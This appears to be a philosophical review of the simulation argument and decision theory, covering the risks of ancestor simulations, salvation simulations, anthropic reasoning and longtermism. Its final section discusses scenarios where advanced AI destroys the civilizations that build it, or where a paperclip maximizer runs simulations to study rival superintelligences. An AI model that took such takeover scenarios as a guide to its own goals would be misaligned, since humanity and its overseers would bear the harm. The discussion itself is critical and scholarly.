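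He adds that Margaret can draw conclusions before the program exists. If she expects to run it, for reasons that would apply equally in base reality, she can infer that she is simulated, and if she expects to refrain for such reasons, she can infer that she is not. If she knows she will never use the program, she has little reason to write it.

### From one person to a civilization

Greene thinks we should start from Margaret's reasoning when considering our own case. If a rational civilization in base reality would refrain from running ancestor simulations, nobody lives in a simulation made by such a civilization. People therefore have some reason to think they are unsimulated if they expect their own civilization to refrain for reasons that would also apply in base reality.

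Margaret is certain that running the program would kill her if she is simulated, but we do not know how simulators would respond to us. Greene replies that the harm of ending our world would be many times greater than the benefit of running ancestor simulations. If it were a thousand times greater, we should refrain from running them if the risk of ending our world is above about 0.1%. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that we are simulated and, if so, a 10% chance that simulators would end our world for running simulations puts the risk at 0.5%, about five times that threshold.

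Simulators might also allow a few layers of simulation before ending one. That would lower the risk, but we would not know how many layers they allow or how many already exist.

A more important difference is that Margaret's simulator is Margaret herself, while ours might be reckless, indifferent to being shut down, or so unlike us that our decisions are no evidence of theirs. If simulations took few enough resources to run, one careless individual could run many worlds. Greene answers that the same is true of other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons or destructive nanobots. Either advanced civilizations learn to keep these from reckless individuals, or they tend to destroy themselves, in which case Bostrom's first claim is true.

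He also notes that reckless simulators would give us no extra reason to run simulations. We might then be simulated even if our own civilization refrains, so deciding to refrain would no longer make running simulations look safe. This could end the wavering, and causal decision theory would then recommend restraint, as evidential decision theory does.

This is a good defense of his advice, but it weakens his inference that we are unsimulated. If our simulators might not reason as we do, our own restraint is weak evidence that they showed any, and it gets weaker the more they might differ from us.

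### Harris's argument against being simulated

Harris argues that Bostrom's second claim, that almost no mature civilizations run ancestor simulations, is probably true because running them is dangerous. This makes the simulation hypothesis less likely without assuming that mature civilizations lose interest in their ancestors or develop moral objections to simulating them.

The argument assumes, for the sake of argument, that many civilizations run simulations. Advanced civilizations inside those simulations would presumably run their own, so if we are simulated, we have no reason to think that only one or two levels separate us from base reality. But finite computers cannot support endless nesting, and at some point they will be unable to handle one more simulation, which Harris calls the "back-breaking" simulation. Any civilization that cares about its survival and does not know that it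 is in base reality therefore has a reason not to run simulations.

Harris gives three answers to the objection that any particular simulation is very unlikely to be the one that breaks the system. First, if one civilization can reasonably dismiss the danger, so can all of them, yet some really are in danger. Second, a civilization might survive starting its own simulations and then perish because people inside them started more. Third, simulators who fear for their own survival may end any simulation that starts to run others, long before the computers reach their limit.

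The first answer is weak because each ticket holder in a lottery can reasonably expect to lose, even though someone will win. The third is much stronger because it does not require our civilization to be near the limit. Harris also concludes from it that if we are simulated, we are probably in a simulation that does not allow further simulations.

Human behavior gives some reason to doubt that advanced civilizations would be so careful. People keep burning fossil fuels and building nuclear weapons despite the dangers. Harris attributes this largely to ignorance and the difficulty of collective action. A country that cuts its emissions or disarms alone may lose out to its rivals, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a civilization that refrains from simulating protects itself whatever others do. Harris adds that civilizations advanced enough to run simulations have already survived other dangers,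 which is some evidence that they respond to danger.

Cheaper computing would not remove the risk either, because what we learn about computers may not apply to a machine that simulates us, as Birch also argues.

Even so, a good reason to refrain is not enough for Harris's conclusion, because Bostrom's second claim requires almost every mature civilization to refrain. In the first worked example, one civilization in a hundred matured, and each that ran simulations ran a million. Simulated people would then outnumber the rest unless at least 9,999 in 10,000 mature civilizations refrained. If each simulating civilization ran two trillion, one exception in 20 billion mature civilizations would be enough to produce as many simulated people as unsimulated ones. A civilization might run simulations because it is wrongly confident that it lives in base reality, or because it values the results more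 than its own survival.

Harris's argument also becomes weaker as more people accept it. If nearly everyone refrains, hardly anyone is simulated, and a civilization that knows this has less to fear from running simulations. This is Margaret's wavering on a larger scale. The argument can still work if civilizations keep a little doubt, since even a 0.1% risk may be too much when the stakes are a thousand to one. But then the civilizations that refrain have not fully accepted its conclusion.

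### Choosing the fate of simulated people

Margaret is in danger only because of a rule in her own program. She could have written a kinder rule, which shows any simulated Margaret who runs the program convincing but false results and lets her live out her life. If we value that outcome at 0 and there are nine simulations, running the program is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, so evidential decision theory now recommends running it. Margaret's choice of the kinder rule is evidence that anyone simulating her chose it too.

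Greene notes that if we programmed our simulations to end before their inhabitants could run their own, we would likewise have evidence that anyone simulating us had done the same.

Tomasik (2013), in *Implications of Evidential Decision Theory*, quotes an essay in which Paul Almond argues that if our civilization decides to develop the ability to run simulations, other civilizations are more likely to have decided the same, including any that might be simulating us. Almond calls this "meta-causing" their decision. In his view, deciding to use the ability makes it still more likely that we are simulated, and deciding not to acquire it makes it less likely. Similarly, if we build many simulated worlds in which certain things happen, we may meta-cause our own simulators to make those things happen to us. Almond takes this as an argument for kindness to the people we simulate. Tomasik concludes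 that even for our own sake we should ensure that simulated people are treated well, and that religious fundamentalists do not gain control of enormous computers.

Some people have applied the idea to life after death. A future civilization could create simulated people who live ordinary lives, die, and then wake in a long and pleasant afterlife with those they loved. These would be new people, so the civilization would not have to reconstruct the dead. If it ran nine such histories for every original one, and the people in all of them made the same plans, nine-tenths of everyone who made those plans would have an afterlife. Supporters imagine a secular movement that raises money for such simulations, works to prevent human extinction so that somebody survives to run them, and takes comfort from its progress. An evidential decision theorist could join partly in the hope of an afterlife, and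 others might join because they think it would be kind to the people they create.

If the afterlives in this plan last thousands of times as long as ordinary lives, nearly all the experience in a world that has them belongs to people who have already died. If we apply the self-sampling assumption to moments of experience, finding ourselves in an ordinary life would be evidence against living in such a world. That evidence is weaker if we compare ourselves only with people who cannot yet tell whether they have an afterlife.

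### Salvation simulations

Saad develops the idea into a strategy for reducing catastrophic risks. He describes "salvation simulations", whose inhabitants seem to face grave dangers but cannot succumb to them, and "doom simulations", whose inhabitants will succumb whatever they do. Evidence that we will one day run many salvation simulations would be good news, because it would raise the probability that we are in one now. Saad suggests that we could give ourselves such evidence by setting up a fund to pay for salvation simulations once they become possible.

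Among the many variants he considers are "totem" simulations, whose inhabitants have an easy test that reveals they are simulated. Running many of these would make it less likely that people without such a test, like us, are simulated, and would therefore lower our risk of shutdown. He also warns that if we studied catastrophes by simulating large numbers of conscious people who suffer them, we would raise the probability that we are such people. Simulating many short-lived civilizations would likewise lower our own life expectancy. One precaution is to run such research simulations without conscious people.

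Saad also warns that an early enough catastrophe would prevent a civilization from ever running salvation simulations. Suppose ours is the only civilization in base reality and has a 20% chance of perishing before it can run any. If it perishes, there are no salvation simulations for us to be in. If it survives, we are safe whether or not we are in one. If we divide our credence only among the observers within each possible world, the fund leaves our risk at 20%.

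Suppose instead that 100 civilizations in base reality set up the same fund, 20 perish, and the other 80 each run nine salvation simulations of their own dangerous period. There are then 100 original histories and 720 simulated ones, and only 20 of the 820 end in catastrophe. By the indifference principle, someone living through that period should put their risk at about 2.4%. Saad's strategy therefore offers more against early catastrophes if there are many civilizations that make correlated choices but do not all survive or perish together.

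### Our status is already fixed

An obvious objection is that choosing to run simulations cannot change our own situation. Either we are simulated or we are not, and if we are, the simulators have presumably already decided what kind of simulation to run. Saad accepts that we control neither of these things. Under causal decision theory, hoping that we are in a salvation simulation therefore gives us no reason to pay for one.

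In the example, the same 20 civilizations perish whether or not the other 80 run salvation simulations. The risk falls from 20% to 2.4% only because the simulations add 720 histories whose inhabitants fear a catastrophe that cannot happen. This does not help someone who wants as few civilizations as possible to perish. Someone who cares about everyone's welfare may welcome the additional lives if they go well, but causal decision theory can count that benefit too, at least for the people we create ourselves. Only someone who cares especially about their own survival should regard the lower figure as good news in itself.

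Saad replies that we should be unsure which decision theory is right, since experts disagree. One response is to average an act's value under each theory, weighted by our credence in that theory. Suppose you have 90% credence in causal decision theory and 10% in evidential decision theory, and a contribution to the fund costs one unit. Under causal decision theory, the contribution has no benefit, so it is worth -1. Under evidential decision theory, it has a benefit of 50 units, so it is worth 49. The average is 0.9 × -1 + 0.1 × 49 = 4, so you should contribute even though you think causal decision theory is probably right.

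This reasoning is known as the evidentialist's wager. It tends to favor evidential decision theory because the stakes are often much higher under that theory, which also counts what correlated choosers elsewhere will probably do. Critics can object that the theory with the highest stakes then decides the choice almost regardless of how plausible it is. Saad mentions ways to limit this, including procedures in which representatives of each theory bargain or vote, as in a parliament. He thinks most approaches that account for both uncertainty and stakes would still give some support to his strategy, but he says few people have explored them.

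The wager's figures depend on whose interests the chooser counts. If the 50 units come mainly from lowering the chooser's own risk of death, a chooser who cares equally about everyone should not count them.

Greene's and Harris's advice holds up better against the causal objection, because they describe a danger that our actions could cause: starting to run simulations could lead simulators to end our world. A causal decision theorist can decide not to run them for that reason, without treating the decision as evidence about anything, if their credence that we are simulated is high enough.

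### Would running simulations be evidence at all?

Thomas argues that choosing to run many simulations need not make us more confident that we are simulated, although every argument so far has assumed that it should. Suppose you discover a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulated worlds, or find that you are about to run them yourself. Either discovery raises the odds that you are simulated only if a simulated person is more likely to make it than an unsimulated one, given everything else you know. And simulated people might make such discoveries very rarely.

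Thomas illustrates this with an example in which people in base reality create 100 simulated worlds, the people in each of those create 100 more, and the process stops there. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. If all the worlds have equal populations, your odds of being simulated start at 10,100 to 1. Once you learn that your world contains simulations, you can only be in one of 101 worlds, 100 of which are simulated. The odds fall to 100 to 1, which is still high enough that you should be confident you are simulated.

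The reasoning in this example applies if you know that the laboratory really contains simulated worlds. If you know only that its computers appear to contain them, the argument depends on how often simulated people would see such computers. Thomas sees no reason to think that simulated people would see them much more often than unsimulated people do.

Thomas's own expected-ratio argument need not favor being simulated, even if we find many simulations. If we assume that we are unsimulated, the discovery does raise the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. But the argument compares us with people whose evidence is relevantly like ours, and our evidence would now include the discovery. We should therefore compare ourselves with people who have made similar discoveries, and the expected ratio among them may be no higher than before.

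Whether you should become more or less confident that you are simulated depends on how many simulated worlds reach the stage we have reached. In Carlsmith's reply to Thomas, you had 90% credence in a world without simulations and 10% in one with 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, so your credence that you were simulated was about 9.9%. Suppose you then learn that your own civilization is about to run simulations, which rules out the first world. Your credence rises to about 99% if every simulated civilization also reaches this point, and falls to zero if none does. It ends up above 9.9% only if more than about one in 900 of them reaches this point.

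Margaret easily meets the condition because her program simulates her life up to the moment she chooses, so many simulated Margarets face the same choice. Greene is therefore right that her choice is evidence that she is simulated. The case of a civilization is less clear. Simulators worried about nested simulations might end each run well before its inhabitants could start their own, or simulate only earlier centuries. A civilization that came close to running simulations would then have evidence that it lived in base reality. If the simulators follow a rule like Margaret's, a civilization that has started its simulations and survived can be sure that it is not in one of theirs. Harris also recognizes that a successful run would be evidence against living in a simulation that prevents further ones.

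Likewise, a salvation or afterlife simulation can reassure its sponsors only if its inhabitants also sponsor simulations of the same kind. Otherwise, the sponsors could tell from their own plans that they were not inside one. But a finite computer cannot support endless levels of real simulations, so at some level the people who tried to build them would have to fail, receive false results, or enter their afterlife before the machines started.

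A fund set up in advance avoids part of this problem, because simulating people who sign a pledge takes far less computing than simulating people who carry it out. But if most pledges are never kept, signing one is weak evidence that anyone ran the simulations.

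## Should we plan for the far future as though we were not simulated?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual case for it depends on how many people could live in the future. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, cites an estimate by Bostrom that our civilization might one day include about 10^52 people. Even a tiny improvement in their prospects could then outweigh anything we do for people alive today.

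This reasoning assumes that we live near the start of such a civilization. Carlsmith notes that simulating a future of that size would take huge amounts of computing power, so if we are simulated, we probably don't live near the start of one. Hanson gives a similar reason for his advice to live more for today.

### Acting like Napoleon

People commonly reply, as Mowshowitz did to Musk, that we can ignore the possibility that we are simulated because far more is at stake in base reality. Suppose a long-term act is worth 10,000 in base reality and nothing in a simulation, which will end before the benefits arrive. A short-term act, such as curing someone's illness, is worth 1 in either case. If you have 20% credence that you are simulated, the long-term act has an expected value of 0.8 × 10,000 = 8,000 and is still the better choice. You would have to be more than 99.99% sure that you were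 simulated before the short-term act was better.

Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's version of this reply. Vassar says that if you think you are Napoleon, you should act like Napoleon even if everyone else who thinks so is in a mental institution, because your actions matter a lot if you are right.

In the interview *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), Carlsmith says that planning for the far future as though we were not simulated is a reasonable first pass, at least for someone who cares about everyone impartially. He argues that if people seemed to be in a position to shape an enormous future, we would want them to be especially concerned with the case in which they really are. He adds that this reasoning is incomplete and that he has thought much less about the practical implications than about the simulation argument.

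His own constraint on belief adds a complication. If we are *not* simulated, simulated people like us are probably rare, perhaps because civilizations like ours never become advanced enough to create them. The worlds in which our actions are supposed to matter most may therefore have smaller futures than longtermists expect. This lowers the 10,000, though probably not to anywhere near 1.

Wiblin briefly raises a bigger complication in the same interview. He says that if simulators run many slightly different versions of our world, your choice may affect what very similar people in the other versions do, which raises the stakes inside simulations again. He doesn't pursue the point, but Tomasik's argument depends on it.

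### Choosing for every copy

Tomasik suggests that you think of yourself as all your copies at once. A copy, in his sense, is any physical system whose high-level decision-making mirrors yours, so that it decides whatever you decide, even if its surroundings are different. Like Turchin and colleagues, he expects most simulations to be short. If you decide to help people now, all your copies do the same and the people around each of them benefit, but if you work for the far future, only the copies in base reality achieve anything.

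Suppose there is a 50% chance that you are the only version of yourself and a 50% chance that a million simulated copies exist beside the original. A causal reasoner might split their credence between these two possible worlds, then divide each half equally among the observers in that world. They would be just over 50% confident of being the original, and value the long-term act at about 5,000 and the short-term act at 1.

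Someone choosing for all copies at once adds up the good everyone would do by acting alike. The long-term act is worth 10,000 in either world, since each has one original. The short-term act is worth 1 if the original is alone and 1,000,001 if the copies exist, an average of 500,001. The short-term act is now worth about 50 times as much as the long-term one.

The two reasoners disagree only because they are unsure whether the copies exist. If they were sure the copies existed, the causal reasoner would have one chance in 1,000,001 of being the original, and would value the long-term act at about 0.01 and the short-term act at 1. The person choosing for everyone would value the long-term act at 10,000 and the short-term act at 1,000,001. Both would favour the short-term act by about 100 to 1.

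This explains why Tomasik thinks his argument needs only a modest probability that simulations are common, perhaps 1% or even 0.01%. People who favor working for the far future reply that they might not be simulated, in which case that work could have an astronomical impact and helping people now could not. Tomasik answers that helping people now may also have an astronomical impact, because a person's reasoning determines what all their copies do.

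### Two rules of self-location

The causal reasoner in the example used the self-sampling assumption. Armstrong's (2011) *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* defines this as keeping the ordinary probability of each possible world, then treating yourself as a random member of a chosen group of observers within that world. In the example, the group contains only your copies. Under the rival self-indication assumption, you treat yourself as a random choice from all the observers you might be, across all possible worlds, so worlds that contain more of them become more probable.

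Carlsmith illustrates the difference with an example in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates one person in a white room, and if it lands tails, a million people in identical rooms. If you wake in such a room and know all this, your credence in heads should be one half under the self-sampling assumption and about one in a million under the self-indication assumption.

A causal reasoner who uses the self-indication assumption reaches the same verdict as someone choosing for all copies. The possible world with copies contains 1,000,001 observers and the other contains one, so the chance of being an original is 2 in 1,000,002, or 1 in 500,001. The long-term act is worth about 0.02 and the short-term act 1, which again favours the short-term act by 50 to 1. Armstrong observes that an evidential decision theorist who uses the self-sampling assumption usually acts like a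 causal decision theorist who uses the self-indication assumption, so we cannot infer either someone's decision theory or their rule of self-location from their behaviour alone.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves a related result using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of each awakening. Conitzer considers games in which the effect of Beauty's choice on her total payout never depends on what she does at other awakenings. If she follows causal decision theory and the self-indication assumption, she always maximizes her expected payout as judged before the experiment, but if she uses the self-sampling assumption instead, she sometimes fails to. The choice between the long-term and short-term acts has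 the same additive structure, since the amount of good each copy adds doesn't depend on what the other copies do.

Conitzer cautions against concluding that the self-indication assumption is correct. In another of his games, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she assumes that her other two choices match each other. Pressing Right now then gains her $100 whether the other two are Left or Right, so as a causal reasoner she presses Right every time and receives $100 instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing Left. Her beliefs about which awakening this is do not cause the loss. The simulated branches that compete for a hundred places have a similar problem, because what one branch gains depends on what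 the others do.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, look for beliefs about one's location that work in a wider range of cases. They start from an idea Neal also uses, that the chooser in Newcomb's problem may be a simulation run by the predictor. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy one could have chosen in advance is among those that causal decision theory recommends given such beliefs.

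### Counting copies twice

Combining the self-indication assumption with choosing for all copies risks counting the copies twice. Someone who does both first raises their credence that the copies exist because there would be so many of them, then multiplies the value of the short-term act by the same number. The table shows which act is better, and by how much, for different probabilities that the million copies exist.

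| Way of choosing | One in a million | 50% | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, with self-sampling | Long-term, 10,000 to 1 | Long-term, 5,000 to 1 | Short-term, 100 to 1 |
| Causal, with self-indication | Long-term, 5,000 to 1 | Short-term, 50 to 1 | Short-term, 100 to 1 |
| For all copies, with self-sampling | Long-term, 5,000 to 1 | Short-term, 50 to 1 | Short-term, 100 to 1 |
| For all copies, with self-indication | Short-term, 50 to 1 | Short-term, 100 to 1 | Short-term, 100 to 1 |

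If this is a mistake, it matters most when the copies are unlikely. If their probability is one in a million, counting them once leaves the long-term act far ahead, but counting them twice puts it behind.

Double counting can also guarantee a loss. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni, 2024) discusses a pair of bets that does this. In a version with round figures, Beauty can bet before she sleeps that the coin will land heads, winning $15.20 if it does and losing $14.90 if not. At each awakening she can bet on tails, winning $5.10 if right and losing $19.90 if wrong. Under the self-indication assumption, her credence in tails on waking is two-thirds. If she also reasons evidentially, she expects to make the same bet at both awakenings and win $10.20 in total if the coin landed tails. The second bet then looks slightly favourable, as the first did before she slept. But if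 she accepts every bet, she loses $4.70 however the coin lands.

DiGiovanni does not think this refutes the combination. If your evidence makes one world more likely, and that world also contains more people whose choices correlate with yours, he sees no principled objection to considering both facts. He also finds it odd to adjust your beliefs about the world to suit your decision theory or how much you care about other people. If Beauty can commit before the experiment to refusing the losing combination, she will. Otherwise, he argues, she should act on what she believes when she wakes.

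This defence of the beliefs is reasonable, but it gives longtermists and their critics little reason to double-count when they plan. Someone deciding in advance how every copy should divide its efforts can use the original probabilities and count each beneficiary once.

The answer also depends on what you value. Armstrong distinguishes between people who want the greatest total wellbeing, people who want the highest average, and selfish people who care about no other copy. Suppose you choose for all copies but care about the average benefit per copy. The short-term act gives an average of 1 in either world. The long-term act gives 10,000 if the original is alone and about 0.01 if it has a million copies, so its expected value is about 5,000. You therefore choose the long-term act, as the causal reasoner with the self-sampling assumption does, even though you have taken all the copies into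 account.

### Tomasik's estimate

The 10,000 and the million are invented. Tomasik tries to estimate the real ratio between the value of long-term and short-term acts with a model that has five main quantities:

- N is the amount of conscious experience that an average civilization's computers will support once it is about to spread into space.
- E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth over the next century or two, including that of animals.
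- T is how much more it matters, on average, to influence a unit of future experience than a unit of present experience. Digital minds might feel more intensely and be easier to influence.
- D is a discount for the difficulty of helping beings in the distant future.
- F is the share of all future experience that occurs in detailed simulations of planets at roughly our stage.

For every real planet like ours, there are then about F × N / E simulated ones. A long-term act affects only the real planet's future and is worth N × T × D. A short-term act helps on the real planet and all the simulated ones, so it is worth E + F × N. Dividing the first value by the second gives

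long-term value / short-term value = (T × D) / (E/N + F)

Tomasik thinks E/N may be below 10^-30. Unless F is also that small, the ratio is close to T × D / F, which doesn't depend on the size of the future. A larger future contains more people to help, but it also has more computing power to simulate us.

He sets D at one in a thousand. This combines a factor of one-tenth for our poor knowledge of which acts will help in the long run with a factor of one-hundredth for later generations, or AI systems, undoing what we do. He sets T at 10,000 because 0.01% of future experience might be 100 million times as intense as ours. He sets F at one in a million, assuming that one part in 10,000 of future experience goes to ancestor simulations and that 1% of those cover a period like ours. These guesses are deliberately generous, since unlikely extreme values can dominate an average.

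With these figures the ratio is 10,000 × 0.001 / 0.000001 = 10^7, which still favors the far future by ten million to one. If nobody ever simulated planets like ours, F would be zero and the ratio would be about 10^31. Accounting for simulations therefore reduces the far future's advantage by 24 orders of magnitude but does not reverse it.

Tomasik gets the same formula from causal decision theory with the self-sampling assumption as from choosing for all copies. The simpler example would lead us to expect this, because he treats F as known. If we are unsure of F, the two methods give different results. Suppose F has a 50% chance of being zero and a 50% chance of being one in a million. The causal reasoner then favours the far future by about 5 × 10^30 to 1, and the person choosing for all copies favours it by about 20 million to 1.

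With Tomasik's other two figures, T × D is 10, and F cannot exceed 1, so no value of F could reverse the verdict. The short-term act can win only if future experience is less intense, or the far future harder to influence, than he assumes. He thinks a T of 1 is closer to the truth if most simulations serve research, and at that value the short-term act wins once F exceeds one in a thousand. He says F could be close to 100% or below 10^-15. Given this uncertainty, he favours a mixture of short-term work, far-future work and further research on the question, although he concedes that someone who simply maximizes expected value might lean towards the far future.

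### Does help inside a simulation count?

Tomasik considers the objection that simulations might last a long time, in which case people in them would also have a far future to protect. He replies that the formula already allows for this. Long simulations would use nearly all their computing for later periods, which would make F small, and he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that F is extremely small. A civilization's computers also cannot simulate more future experience than their capacity allows, so more is probably at stake in the real far future. Carlsmith adds that if our simulation did have a vast future full of simulations, we would have to apply the simulation argument again and ask whether we were in one of those later simulations.

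If base reality had unlimited computing power, simulators might run whole universes from beginning to end. Tomasik thinks the civilizations inside would then run simulations of their own, and most of our copies would be in those nested simulations. If nearly all civilizations die out before they spread into space, there will be few simulations, but the far future will also matter much less.

Perhaps simulated people are not conscious and cannot benefit from our help. Tomasik replies that anyone who believes this should also care less about the far future, since most of the minds in the largest futures would be digital. This is a good reply to longtermists who count those minds, but not to someone who hopes for a long future of biological people.

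Another objection is that helping a million nearly identical people matters little more than helping one. Tomasik finds this intuitively wrong and borrows an argument against it from Bostrom. If the universe is infinite, every possible human experience probably occurs somewhere whatever we do, so if duplicates added nothing, causing pain would be harmless. Tomasik also expects small differences between simulations, so your copies could make the same decision without having identical brain states.

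Tomasik gives little weight to the idea that a simulated person could influence the far future by teaching the simulators something. Simulators who wanted discoveries would do better to use AI systems than to simulate a planet of primates, and one simulation among many would add little to what they know. We also might not want to help them, because their values could be opposed to ours.

A more damaging objection, at least for the running example, is that some simulations may contain you but not the people you want to help. Tomasik notes that simulators could run about seven billion times as many simulations with one conscious mind as with the whole human population. He gives these single-mind simulations limited weight, because simulators who create only you are probably rare and convincingly faking everyone you meet may be harder than simulating them. But a modest number of them would change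 the result. If only one in 50 of the million simulated copies shares a world with the people the short-term act would help, there are 20,000 useful copies, and the short-term act is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20,001 = 10,001, which makes the two acts almost exactly equal in value.

Tomasik is more worried about a problem with the kind of short-term act he favours most, reducing wild-animal suffering by shrinking habitats. With fewer animals, each simulation would take less computing power. If a 10% reduction in wildlife led simulators to run 10% more Earths, there would be almost as much suffering as before. He replies that simulators doing research might need only a certain number of runs and might use the freed computing power for something that involves less suffering, but nobody knows whether they would.

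### The world your choices shape

Some people deny that we should give weight to our copies merely because they are numerous. In the comments on *Our Reality*, an essay arguing that a paperclip maximizer is simulating us, Nesov argues that you should care about the world your choices shape, regardless of where most instances of you are. If someone wrote down a huge number that encodes your mind, Nesov says, you would have no reason to take that into account. For now, Nesov regards base reality as the world that matters.

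Nesov also objects to asking how likely you are to be in a particular place within a world. All your instances in a world act together to shape it, so a world should not count extra for containing more of them. This is a good argument against counting copies twice, but it does not by itself refute Tomasik, who can give each possible world its original probability and still count everyone who benefits. In the running example, the world with copies keeps its 50% probability, but a million more people receive help there. To leave them out, Nesov needs the separate claim that what happens in simulations is not our concern, which is hard to accept if the people in them are conscious.

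Another commenter replies that if we are simulated, the simulation and its owners *are* the world our choices shape. The owners might end it, or we might negotiate with them. If they are simulating a hypothetical civilization, there may be no original version of us in base reality whose future we could protect. Tomasik makes a similar point about worlds that exist only as simulations, and thinks such worlds strengthen the case for short-term help.

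### Shutdown as a discount

The possibility of shutdown affects long-term plans even if we can't prevent it. Saad points out that a small but constant chance of shutdown each year reduces the expected value of later outcomes more than that of earlier ones. At 0.1% a year, a world would last 1,000 years on average. It would have about a 90% chance of surviving the next century, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving the next 10,000 years.

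This discount applies only if we are simulated, so it is less severe than it looks. Suppose that base reality has a billion years ahead of it, and that you have 20% credence in living in a simulation with a 0.1% yearly risk of shutdown. Our world then has an 80% chance of lasting a billion years and a 20% chance of lasting about 1,000, so its expected duration is about 800 million years. The possibility of shutdown therefore lowers the value of the unsimulated future by only a fifth. Multiplying the two percentages to get a yearly risk of 0.02%, and so an expected duration of 5,000 years, would be a mistake, because the risk exists only if we are simulated.

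The multiplication is wrong because the yearly risk does not stay constant for someone who is unsure whether they are simulated. If our world survives for 1,000 years, that is some evidence that it is not a simulation of this kind, and the credence that it is one falls from 20% to about 8%. Saad is right that shutdown risk weakens the case for prioritizing the far future, but with a starting credence of 20%, it does not weaken it by much. Tomasik's argument is a stronger challenge to longtermism because it raises the value of helping people now.

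Saad notes that a shutdown today would end billions of lives early and might destroy an immense amount of potential value. But our universe will eventually stop producing anything of value, and some last generation will probably have its lives and projects cut short whatever happens. From an impartial point of view, then, how bad a shutdown would be depends on the future it would prevent, and it might be the least bad outcome for a world headed for vast suffering. Some moral theories give extra weight to preventing suffering, and on these shutdown might be better even if the future would contain more happiness than suffering.

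The same comparison limits how much we should give up to avoid shutdown. If simulations are usually short, ending ours early would not destroy a billion years of civilization. Suppose the simulators would have stopped our world in 200 years, but something we do leads them to stop it in 100. With eight billion people alive throughout, the loss is 800 billion years of life, which is enormous but far smaller than the loss of a future with 10^52 people. Someone who discounts the far future because simulations are short cannot use the full value of that future to justify precautions against shutdown.

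## What would the arrival of superintelligent AI mean for a simulated world?

The arrival of superintelligence is one of the likelier causes of a simulation's end, which matters if simulations are usually short. Saad lists it among the events that could bring on a shutdown, as do Turchin and colleagues. AI also affects an earlier step of the simulation argument, because it may determine how many civilizations survive long enough to run simulations.

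### Does AI risk make simulations rarer?

Bostrom's original simulation argument did not mention the AI that would make simulations possible or the existential risks that come with it. *Linking simulation argument to the AI risk* (Cirkovic, 2015) argues that these subjects are connected, and that in a range of plausible scenarios the connection makes it less likely that we live in a simulation.

Bostrom's formula shows how this could happen. In the first worked example, one civilization in a hundred matured, one mature civilization in a hundred ran a million simulations, and about 99% of people were simulated. Suppose that building advanced AI destroys all but one in a thousand of the civilizations that would otherwise have matured. Then p × i × n falls from 100 to 0.1, and only about 9% of people are simulated. But if each simulating civilization ran two trillion simulations instead of a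 million, nearly everyone would still be simulated.

Cirkovic concludes that we should give higher priority to "traditional" existential risks, such as the misuse of biotechnology, nuclear winter and supervolcanoes. It makes sense that a lower credence in being simulated would have this effect, because in a simulation we would also have to consider the risk of shutdown, and the past eruptions in the geological record may never have happened. But this is no reason to neglect AI, at least if simulations are rarer because AI destroys the civilizations that build it.

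An AI that destroyed its makers might run simulations itself. *How does AI risk affect the simulation hypothesis* suggests that such an AI might be curious about humans as a kind of ancestor, might keep them in a digital zoo, and might see the ethics of creating digital minds differently than people do. Suppose, in the example, that AI systems replace all the civilizations they destroy, and one in 10,000 of these systems runs a million simulations of people like its makers. The simulated fraction then rises back to about 52%.

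So AI risk makes simulations rarer only if the AIs that replace civilizations have little interest in simulating them. One reader of the post doubted that curiosity would lead an AI to use much computing power on such simulations. Another replied that even an AI hostile to its makers would want to know what other AIs it might meet.

### A simulator that studies its rivals

Before Miller and Turchin wrote their letter asking a paperclip maximizer not to turn us off, they explained in *Our Reality* why they believe it exists. In their account, the maximizer, which almost certainly wants something other than paperclips, expects to spread through the universe and meet other superintelligences that also want as many resources as possible. It therefore studies the superintelligences that civilizations like ours create. If it knew what these rivals were likely to value, it could decide how much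 to invest in its defenses, avoid some wars, and perhaps begin trading before it met anyone.

It starts with biological species because evolution can produce far fewer kinds of mind than engineers can. The hypothesis has four premises:

1. We will probably create a paperclip maximizer.
2. Humans are a fairly typical technological species, so civilizations often create such maximizers.
3. Maximizers will devote significant resources to working out what other superintelligences they will meet.
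4. We are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most conscious observers like us.

The third premise relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Miller and Turchin claim that their hypothesis explains a long list of facts, including these:

| What we observe | Their explanation |
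|---|---|
| We live shortly before the creation of superintelligence | The simulations concentrate on this period |
| We see no aliens | Only civilizations that aliens leave alone are worth simulating |
| We live early in the history of the universe | AIs that arise early take up more space, so the maximizer studies their makers more |
| Humans are racing to build AI they may not control | Wiser species create a narrower range of AIs, so the maximizer needs fewer simulations of them |
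| The world contains terrible suffering | The maximizer is indifferent to it |
| Most people believe they are not simulated | Their beliefs have to match those of people in base reality |
| History has no satisfying plot | The maximizer wants data, not entertainment |

The list is weaker evidence than it seems, because we would expect most of these things in base reality too. Suffering and untidy history can occur without a simulator, and rivalry between companies and governments is enough to explain a race. Miller and Turchin also count both the complexity of our world and the simplicity of its physical laws as evidence for their view, though they admit that these points are in tension.

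They list several ways they could be wrong. All superintelligences might be able to predict each other using game theory, so none would need to run simulations. Intelligent life might be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that the maximizer expects never to meet a rival. Or it might get its answer from simulations that contain no conscious people. On this last point, one reader noted that engineers who simulate cars and airplanes do not model every molecule. A simplified model of humanity might be enough to predict roughly what AI we would build.

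Another reader answered that the maximizer would need to simulate only brains in detail, and perhaps only those of the people who shape AI. This would take less computation, but the hypothesis would then apply to fewer people. Anyone who is certain of being conscious and has no influence over AI would have evidence against being in such a simulation.

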